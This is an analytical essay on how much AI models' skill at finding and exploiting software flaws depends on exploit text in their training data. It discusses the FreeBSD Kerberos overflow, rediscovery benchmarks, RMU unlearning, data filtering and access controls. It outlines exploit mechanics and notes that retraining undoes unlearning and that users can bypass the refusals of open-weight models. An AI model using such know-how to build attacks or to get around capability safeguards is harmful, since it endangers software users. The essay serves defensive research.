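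Old bug reports can also describe a flaw without revealing how serious it is. The fuzzer Syzkaller first detected one of the known Linux flaws in Anthropic's N-day test in November 2024, when it recorded an illegal read. Carlini and colleagues explain that the kernel then also wrote to the same wrong position, which is far more useful to an attacker, but the tool reports only the first bad access. Someone who later noticed the write would have found something new, but with a public report to guide the search.

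Some fixes leave part of the flaw behind. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability completely. In *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, agents had to write inputs that crashed the old version of a program, and some of those inputs crashed the repaired version too. The researchers traced 18 of these cases, in 15 projects, to incomplete patches, and one of the flaws was still in the latest version of the software. A model that finds what remains of such a flaw may have trained on the patch that was supposed to remove it.

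Programmers also copy code, and the flaws in it, from one project to another. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes two earlier tools, ReDeBug and VUDDY, that found unpatched copies of known flaws on a large scale. It also looks for similar mistakes in code that nobody copied. In its study of public fixes, 27 CVE records shared one pattern involving PHP's echo command, which writes text into a web page.

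A model can also rediscover a known flaw without recalling it from its training text. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe three real flaws in browser engines that surfaced while they were building and running a benchmark. Two were zero-days in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty, but the third, in Firefox's engine, duplicated an earlier report. If that report was private, no model could have trained on it.

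A developer could check for a public history by searching the training data for the flawed function's name and distinctive lines of its code. Outsiders can search only the public web, and they can't tell which of the pages they find were in the training data. Carlini and colleagues don't report such a search.

### The flaw in FreeBSD

In CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD routine copied up to 400 bytes into a 96-byte space. The affected module lets the system's network file server use Kerberos, a widely used login system (FreeBSD, 2026). Mythos Preview found the flaw while scanning hundreds of files over several hours, and wrote an exploit that gave an attacker with no account complete control of the server.

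Nicholas Carlini, who reported the flaw, could hardly believe that it was new. He told the developers he was about 99% sure that he was right, but "this feels like something that would have been caught". His message appears in Anthropic's public record of the finding, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*.

Someone had found the same flaw 19 years earlier in a different program, MIT's version of Kerberos. The Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple Kerberos Implementations Authentication Context Stack Overflow Vulnerability* (2007) describes it and prints the faulty instruction, which matches the one in FreeBSD character for character.

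| | MIT Kerberos | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|
| Function | svcauth_gss_validate | svc_rpc_gss_validate |
| Instruction that overflows | Copies the login data without checking that it fits | The same instruction |
| Limit checked earlier | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |
| Flaw became public | September 2007 | March 2026 |

FreeBSD's faulty code dates from 3 November 2008, nearly 14 months after the Kerberos advisory. CERT/CC (2007), a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, had warned that other programs using the same library might be affected. The 2026 repair added the kind of comparison that the invented program lacks. markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, describes the repair as a check that the copy won't overflow.

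flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a hostile blog post, traces both versions to code written at the University of Michigan in 2000. It asserts that Mythos Preview's training data contained the 2007 fix, and that the discovery was therefore "just retrieval". The identical instruction makes the shared origin very plausible. But the post provides no evidence about what the training data contained, or about whether the model made use of the older flaw.

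Some of the post's own evidence suggests that training text mattered less. It reports that AISLE tested eight open-weight models on the FreeBSD flaw and that all eight detected it, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. A model that small is less likely to have memorised one advisory from 2007. The success of all eight suggests that the mistake is easy to recognise in the code, even for a model that has not read about Kerberos.

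Carlini and colleagues suggest that people skip code they assume somebody has already checked, whereas a model can go through almost every important file. This would explain why the flaw survived for 17 years, and it would mean that finding it took thoroughness more than rare knowledge.

Two inexpensive tests could help show whether a model relies on the Kerberos precedent. Researchers could rename the functions and variables in the FreeBSD file, rewrite the copying instruction in an equivalent form, and see whether the model finds the flaw less often. They could also give the model the repaired file. A model matching the code to an advisory from its training text might report the overflow even though the new check prevents it.

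### Rediscovering six flaws

In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested whether other models could find the FreeBSD flaw and five others linked to Mythos Preview. They gave each model the right source file, or two files for FreeBSD, but removed CVE numbers, patches and descriptions of the flaws. The models could read the code but had no internet access. They gave each model three attempts at each flaw and judged by hand whether it had identified the right mistake.

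| Flaw | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, missing length check | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, buffer used after release | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, nested descriptors | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, slice number | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, TCP gaps | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Linux, mismatched flags | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

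GPT-5.5 also found the descriptor flaw once while it was supposed to be looking for the other flaw in the same file. When the models failed, they usually settled on something else in the file that looked suspicious rather than giving no answer.

The flaw with an exact public precedent was the easiest to find, but it was also the simplest, so the test can't show whether the models relied on remembered flaws or found this one because it was simple. David and Gervais call it the most direct memory error of the six, because the dangerous copy and the length the attacker controls are both visible in one place. Finding the OpenBSD flaw requires following several comparisons at once. The test also provides little evidence about Mythos Preview, which it didn't include.

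The Claude model that succeeded is listed in the study as Claude Opus 4.7, but with an identifier dated 14 May 2025. If the identifier is right, the model was finished ten months before the FreeBSD flaw became public, so it can't have learned the answer from Anthropic's disclosure. It could still have trained on the 2007 advisory. GPT-5.5's three successes are harder to interpret because its training data could have included descriptions of the flaw if the data extended past March 2026.

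### From recall to transfer

A model can find a flaw by recall, using training text about that flaw, or by transfer, applying what it learned from text about other flaws. Ruling out recall doesn't rule out transfer, just as a student who solves a new exam problem can't have memorised its solution but may well have learned the method from worked examples.

Suppose a model trained on a hundred accounts of attackers overwriting return addresses is given the invented program, which it has not seen before. It works out that bytes 73 to 76 of a long message would replace the return address, and writes an exploit. Those byte positions are new because they depend on this program's layout, but the idea of overwriting the address may have come directly from those accounts.

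Anthropic's remarks support both sides. Carlini and colleagues didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws, but a general collection of web pages can include exploit text even if nobody added it for that purpose. Carlini and colleagues also say that models have wide knowledge of earlier bugs. They call exploit writing mostly mechanical and say that the building blocks Mythos Preview used were well understood, even where the flaws and the combinations were new.

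They add that most human attackers don't invent techniques either. That is a good reason to take the model's exploits seriously, since an attack doesn't have to be original to work. But human attackers also learn from exploit text, so the comparison doesn't help show that the model's exploits are independent of it.

The FreeBSD exploit shows the difference between finding a flaw and using it. The Kerberos advisory explains the mistake but contains no attack. To take over the server, Mythos Preview had to fit an attack of more than 1,000 bytes into messages with only 200 usable bytes each. It worked out how to do this itself, using a standard technique that rearranges fragments of code already in the kernel. A careful reader of C could spot the missing length check without ever having seen an exploit, but it's much less clear that they would think of building an attack from the kernel's own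 instructions.

The model may have had even more help with known flaws, since it sometimes cited published walkthroughs. Carlini and colleagues don't believe that prior knowledge explains the two Linux exploits they describe in detail, because the model's exploits for zero-days were about as sophisticated. Their argument is reasonable, but most of the zero-day exploits were still secret at the time, so readers had to trust the comparison.

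Exploit text can't be the whole explanation either. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came from the same company a few months apart and had presumably trained on much the same public attack code. Yet Mythos Preview produced working Firefox exploits far more often, so something other than access to the text must account for most of that gap. Exploit text alone also can't easily explain Mythos Preview's unusually reliable V8 exploit, because Seunghyun Lee, who helped build ExploitBench, knew of no public information about its technique. Exploit text may still have been necessary for both models.

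Ordinary code in the training data may also help models find vulnerabilities. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects, and worse on medical devices or industrial controllers. It presents this as a general observation about language models and gives no measurement.

Anthropic's work on closed-source programs is some evidence against a strong version of this view. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from the machine code that vendors ship, search it for flaws, and check any findings against the original machine code. They report flaws in closed-source browsers, desktop operating systems and smartphone firmware. The model was unlikely to have trained on their source code. But it had probably read a lot about the most popular ones, and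 the vendors had not patched any of the flaws when Anthropic published.

### Before and after the training cutoff

One way to measure recall is to compare a model's success on flaws that became public before its training cutoff with its success on later ones. If *S* is the share of flaws that the model handles successfully, the advantage from recall is roughly

*S*(older flaws) − *S*(newer flaws)

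*CyberGym* makes this comparison for four models from 2025. The agent received a program's source code and a description of a flaw (median length 24 words). It had to write an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the repaired one.

| Model | Flaws from before the cutoff | Flaws from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
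| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

Three models did slightly better on the newer flaws and GPT-4.1 did about 40% worse, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The researchers conclude that contamination had a limited effect.

The newer groups are too small to support a much stronger conclusion. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 6.5 percentage points to a rise of nearly 8. A fall of 6.5 points would mean recall explained more than half of the model's earlier successes. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, which could hide an effect or create a false one.

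The descriptions may have made memory less useful by giving every agent some of what it might otherwise have remembered. Lee and colleagues point out that such descriptions can name the vulnerable function. *CyberGym* also tested GPT-4.1 without them, and the agent succeeded on 3.5% of flaws. It succeeded on five of the 142 flaws from after its training cutoff, which is also 3.5%. We would expect similar rates if recall contributed little, although five successes are very few.

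Mythos Preview succeeded with smart contracts and Windows flaws from after its training cutoff, which shows that it can succeed without having seen descriptions of a flaw in training. But neither study reports a comparable figure for older flaws, so they don't measure how much such descriptions would have helped.

Comparing a model's success rates on older and newer flaws cannot measure transfer. Whether the model is tested on flaws from 2020 or 2026, it has trained on the exploit text of earlier decades. That text contributes to both success rates, so subtracting one from the other cancels its benefit. Even a model that had learned everything it knew about attacks from published exploits could show a difference of exactly zero.

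### The experiment that would settle it

Measuring the contribution of exploit text requires two models. One trains on the full collection of text. The other trains on the same collection without published attack code or accounts of how people built attacks. Both then try flaws from after their shared cutoff, and the quantity of interest is

*D* = *S*(full collection) − *S*(collection without exploit text)

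If *D* is close to zero, the ability doesn't depend on exploit text, and if *D* is nearly as large as the full model's success rate, almost all of the ability does. The models would need the same design, amount of training, tools, instructions and number of attempts. Testing them only on new flaws prevents recall from affecting the result.

*D* may differ for finding, proving and exploiting vulnerabilities, so researchers would have to measure it for each. The FreeBSD case suggests that *D* would be small for finding simple memory errors and larger for building exploits, but researchers can't tell how large from one case.

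Removing only the exploit text would be hard, because a good account of an attack also teaches how processors, memory and compilers work. If a filter deleted such accounts, the second model might perform worse only because it understood computers less well. Researchers could limit this problem by replacing the deleted pages with an equal amount of text on low-level programming. The filter could also miss some exploits, since advisories and patch notes sometimes include working attacks.

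The test would also need many flaws. Suppose the full model exploits 20% of them and the filtered model 10%. With 50 flaws, a standard 95% confidence interval for *D* would be about 10 points plus or minus 14, which includes zero. With 200 flaws, it would be about 10 plus or minus 7. Chance differences between training runs would add uncertainty unless researchers trained several models of each kind, and training even one large model is expensive.

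Most researchers outside the large companies can't run this experiment on leading models. David and Gervais, for example, used finished models whose training data they couldn't change. A developer such as Anthropic could run it, but Carlini and colleagues compare Mythos Preview only with other finished Anthropic models. Removing knowledge from a finished model is cheaper, but that is a different experiment because the model has already learned from the text.

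EVOHUNT comes close to adding text, which is easier than removing it. Its playbooks, developed through practice on older flaws, helped an unchanged model exploit newer ones, so some knowledge evidently transferred. The model must already have trained on a great deal of security text, which suggests that it either lacked something in the playbooks or didn't reliably use what it had learned. But the playbooks may have helped mainly by advising how to organise the work rather than by supplying knowledge of attacks.

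### Practice instead of reading

After the initial training on text, developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt, and the training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

This method suits software flaws because a program can do the scoring. In the invented program, a model might send messages of many types and lengths and get a point whenever the sanitizer reports an illegal write. It would learn from the points to send long type 7 messages. Over thousands of different programs, it could learn more generally to compare each length with the space available, without having to read any exploits. If it also got a point for taking control of the program, it could learn to look for return addresses, an idea that people had to write into AEG's templates by hand.

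A model learning through practice has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from its successes. If one attempt in 1,000 works, 10,000 attempts produce about ten successes, but if one in a billion works, they almost certainly produce none. Training on text about exploits could raise a model's initial success rate enough for practice to work. Even if practice then improved the model a thousandfold, that improvement might not have begun without the text. Developers can reduce this dependence by starting with easy programs or by rewarding intermediate steps, such as reaching the faulty code.

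Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison between a model trained on a full collection of text and one trained on the same collection without exploit text. Removing the exploit text might make a large difference before reinforcement learning and almost none afterwards, or it might prevent reinforcement learning from working at all. Researchers would have to test both models before and after the same reinforcement learning.

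Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's results to a different kind of transfer, from general programming to security. Carlini and colleagues say the improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. This is plausible, since both tasks require working out what a program does with an unusual input. But the researchers don't say which tasks the model was trained on, so outsiders can't tell how close that training came to security work.

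*CyberGym* provides weak evidence that such transfer is not automatic. It tested three open-weight models specialised for SWE-bench, a test of fixing reported problems in software. They did well on SWE-bench but reproduced at most 2% of the security flaws in *CyberGym*, compared with 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. All three had 32 billion parameters, making them much smaller than leading models, so the result may reflect their size as much as their training.

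In the same benchmark, more reasoning raised GPT-5's success rate without any change to its training text. On 300 of the flaws, it succeeded 7.7% of the time with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning.

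## What removing exploit text from a model could change

No published experiment shows how much a model's offensive ability depends on exploit text, but a developer could remove the text as a precaution. Filtering deletes chosen material from the training data before training starts, so the model never learns from it. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it fails on tasks that require chosen knowledge but, ideally, keeps its other abilities.

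Training collections are far too large for people to read, so a program has to select what to delete. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built a similar program to collect text for unlearning. They searched GitHub for phrases such as "binary exploitation" and "exploit mitigation bypass". A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for how much detailed instruction on attacks it contained, and they kept only those that scored 9 or more. A developer could use the same test to choose text to delete. It would probably keep most advisories and patches, which identify a mistake without explaining how to attack it.

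### Unlearning with RMU

Li and colleagues' unlearning method is called RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It dates from 2024, and researchers have since built on it. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU spoils these numbers at an early layer, but only for the text the model is supposed to forget:

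1. Collect "forget" text, in this case the GitHub passages, and "retain" text, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles.
2. Keep an unchanged copy of the model and choose one layer to work on.
3. Pick a random direction *u* of length 1 and multiply it by a constant *c*. The result is the target, and it stays the same throughout.
4. Give the model forget text and adjust it so that the activations move towards the target.
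5. Give it retain text and adjust it so that the activations stay close to those of the unchanged copy.
6. Repeat for a few hundred batches of text.

The training minimises one quantity, averaged over the tokens:

loss = |*new* − *c·u*|² on forget text + α × |*new* − *old*|² on retain text

Here *new* and *old* are the activations of the altered model and the unchanged copy, and α sets how strongly the method preserves the model's behavior on ordinary text. For the small model Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used *c* = 6.5 and α = 1,200.

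Suppose each token had only two activations and *u* were (0.6, 0.8), which makes the target (3.9, 5.2). A token of exploit text with activations (−0.1, 2.2) differs from the target by 4 and 3, so it adds 4² + 3² = 25 to the loss. Moving its activations closer to the target reduces the loss, but if the same adjustment shifts one activation of a Wikipedia token by 0.1, it adds 0.1² × 1,200 = 12. The training therefore favours adjustments that change the activations of exploit text and barely change those of ordinary text.

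Li and colleagues first tried to steer the model towards the activations of a novice, then found that a random target direction, which has no meaning, worked as well. The important part was making the activations large, which makes them difficult for later layers to process.

They measured the effect with WMDP-Cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, and MMLU, a general knowledge test that includes a section on computer security. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

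| Model | WMDP-Cyber, before and after | MMLU overall, before and after | MMLU computer security, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 65% → 45% |
| Yi-34B | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 84% → 46% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 80% → 58% |

The three older unlearning methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B lowered the cyber score less than RMU did and damaged general knowledge much more. RMU's overall loss was small, but its loss in the closely related subject of computer security was large. Assuming a model guesses whenever it doesn't know an answer, Yi-34B went from knowing about 33% of the cyber answers to 5%, and from 79% of the ordinary computer-security answers to 28%. Li and colleagues explain that the retain text was general, so it didn't indicate which security knowledge to keep. They had also collected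 programming text to use as retain text, but RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model may fail a question because it has lost the knowledge or can no longer express it. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers from RMU models' activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for a string of characters that would make Yi-34B answer one cyber question. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the RMU version was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

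The protection failed when Li and colleagues trained the altered model further on the forget text, which restored its score on the cyber questions. They concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent this kind of retraining, but anyone can retrain an open-weight model.

*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) breaks cyber knowledge into separate concepts and finds that some remain in models whose overall scores have dropped. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that current tests detect suppressed behaviour well but can't confirm that the knowledge is gone.

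Filtering training data has longer-lasting effects than changing a model after training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens meant to restore the filtered knowledge. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing post-training changes.

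In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from training data instead of whole documents. This slowed their largest models' learning of medicine by a factor of about 7,000, measured in compute, and harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents did. The same approach might help with exploit write-ups, which also teach how processors and memory work, because a filter could remove the attack and keep the explanation. This is speculation, since the attack and the explanation may be much harder to separate than medical and non-medical words.

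None of these results shows how filtering affects an agent's ability to find or exploit software flaws. The largest models tested are also small by current standards.

### Why a quiz is the wrong test

WMDP-Cyber tests more than knowledge of facts. More than half of its questions concern finding flaws and preparing attacks, and some require reading source code or machine code. But a question about the invented program would show the copying instruction and offer four possible answers for what is wrong with it. An agent has to find that instruction among thousands of files, without being told whether the program has a flaw. It can also run the program to test an idea and try another if the first is wrong, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow.

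Tools and repeated attempts can greatly improve a model's performance, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo in Project Naptime, so a model that fails a quiz after unlearning might still do well as an agent.

Li and colleagues accept that a model with a high score may still be unable to carry out an attack. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with one, which is the claim that matters for unlearning. To support the second claim, they checked that RMU also lowered scores on 122 more sensitive biology questions they had kept private, but they made no equivalent check for cyberattacks.

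Some of the quiz questions are also harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that people judged 20 of 128 sampled questions not to test dangerous knowledge. One asked which command changes a file's permissions. If a model started at 58% and lost only the dangerous knowledge, it should still score about 30%, so a method that lowers the score to 25% has removed harmless knowledge too.

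*CyberGym* would be a better test because it requires agents to write inputs that trigger real flaws. Researchers could run the same agent on it before and after unlearning. No one appears to have published such a result for either unlearning or filtering of cyber knowledge. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which presents a successor to RMU, still describes WMDP as a test of forgetting factual knowledge.

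### What an attacker would lose

Without such tests, we can only infer what a model would lose if each kind of training text were removed. The table's estimates of where an agent could get the missing knowledge instead are also inferences.

| Text removed from training | Target's code | Commit history | Web search | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the specific flaw | Partly | Often, after a fix | Yes, once public | Partly |
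| Exploits for other flaws | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Partly, with many attempts |
| General security text | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Ordinary code and documentation | For that program only | For that program only | Partly | Very little |

Removing text about a specific flaw would not hinder an attacker looking for a zero-day, because normally no such text exists. It would prevent a model from recalling N-days, but attackers already have to supply the details of any flaw disclosed after the training cutoff, and the Windows tests showed that a patch with a short advisory can be enough. Defenders would also lose little, because a database of vulnerable versions is more reliable than a model's memory.

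Removing exploit text would probably hinder attackers most in writing exploits for other flaws. A model that had never read about building an attack from fragments of kernel code might find the FreeBSD flaw but fail to exploit it. It could experiment with a debugger, but when an exploit needs several correct steps, the model would get little feedback until most of them worked.

However, an attacker could easily fill the gap. Exploit-DB and Metasploit are public, and an attacker can paste a page from them into the prompt even if the agent has no internet access. Written guidance like EVOHUNT's playbooks would also help, though a model that had never trained on security text might be less able to use it.

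Removing exploit text would hardly affect everyday programming, but it would affect defenders. A maintainer with hundreds of reports needs to know which ones matter, and sometimes only a working exploit can show that, as one did for the FreeBSD flaw. Li and colleagues also included "fuzzing tutorial" in their search terms, and many projects use fuzzing to test their own code. The researchers warn that removing cyber knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers.

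Removing general security text would probably make a model find fewer flaws, especially a weaker model. But an attacker could easily restore some of the knowledge with a prompt like Galea Curmi and Wilde's, since a list of flaw classes fits on a few pages. A large project's commit history also contains many examples of mistakes and their fixes.

Removing exploit text would make a model much less useful to programmers. A model that hasn't learned why an unchecked length is dangerous will write more code with unchecked lengths and miss them when reviewing other people's code. RMU caused much of this damage as a side effect, as the computer-security scores show.

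Removing ordinary code and documentation would do the most to stop attackers, but the model could no longer program. Although an agent can learn a program's own conventions from its source, it can't learn C in a reasonable time from one target's code.

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic writes that any cyber skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities". It had said much the same of Mythos Preview. If that is right, removing exploit text would leave the main source of the skill in place. But these models presumably acquired their general capabilities from training data that included exploit text, so the explanation doesn't show that they could have developed the skill without it.

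### Attempts to hold back cyber ability in training

Anthropic has tried to reduce a model's cyber ability without removing its other skills. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", as ITPro reported. The quoted words do not show whether Anthropic changed the training text, the tasks the model practised on or something else.

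In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi read the model's system card as showing cyber ability similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, despite overall improvement. A successful effort to limit cyber ability would produce this pattern, but so might a modest upgrade whose gains came in other areas. Telling the two explanations apart would require a comparison with a second Opus 4.7 trained without that effort.

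Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's stronger models in many tests, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports gains in programming. But it was weaker at cyber offence, which thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. Refusals don't explain the lower scores, because Anthropic switched off the safeguards for its cyber tests, according to onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*.

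This suggests that programming skill and offensive skill can be separated to some extent. But Opus 5 is also faster than Claude Fable 5 and half the price, so it may just be a smaller model that does worse on the hardest tasks. Avoiding deliberate cyber training isn't enough to keep offensive skill low, as Mythos Preview shows.

### The case for removal

Removing exploit text could still be worthwhile if it made attacks slower or less common. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, written security guidance helped weaker models more than stronger ones, so weaker models might also lose more without such knowledge. Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite, because filtering had a larger effect on their bigger models. However, Rathi and Radford measured knowledge of a subject, and a strong programming model may be able to work out techniques it has never read about.

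Removal would also stop a model from reproducing a ready-made attack on an old flaw, which matters because many systems stay unpatched for months. This would hinder only attackers who can use a chatbot but not a search engine, or who need help adapting what they find. As Li and colleagues point out, once somebody packages an exploit in a public framework, attackers with much less skill can use it, with or without a model.

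The argument for filtering is stronger for open-weight models. Users can bypass the refusals of a model they run themselves, and retraining reversed RMU. Filtering would still work after release and would be hard to undo. An attacker could still paste exploit text into the prompt, but would have to know which text to supply, and the model would have to make use of it without much background. The FreeBSD case suggests that removal hinders writing exploits more than finding flaws. If so, it would also preserve some of the ability that defenders use most.

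### Restricting who can use the ability

So far, developers of the strongest closed models have relied mainly on controlling access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In October 2026 it replaced this arrangement with a Cyber Verification Program that has three levels of access. Security professionals apply for the level that suits their work, and those who qualify get models that block fewer cyber requests.

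Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how one model can serve both groups. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has safeguards that stop it from performing certain cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards. Li and colleagues proposed a similar division in 2024, but in theirs the public would get an unlearned model and approved users would get the original.

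This approach avoids the main drawback of removal, because defenders keep a model that can write exploits and judge which flaws are serious. The developer can also tighten or relax the rules without retraining. But the public version can still write exploits, so protection depends on safeguards that recognise every harmful request and checks that keep attackers out of the approved group, neither of which helps once someone has a copy of the weights.

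Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed defences and rated it weak for access controls. Companies have introduced identity checks, but nobody has measured their effect on misuse. Lbath and colleagues also conclude that restricting the leading models delays the spread of their abilities by only months, because open-weight models catch up. They rated the evidence as strong for only one defence, using programming languages that prevent memory errors. As Android adopted these languages, memory errors fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

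A weak rating for access controls means there is little evidence that they work, but they may still have prevented attacks. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many attacks use language models, and Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to these models. Without that information, it would also be hard to tell whether removing exploit text had reduced misuse. Researchers could at least test removal directly by giving a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same flaws to exploit.
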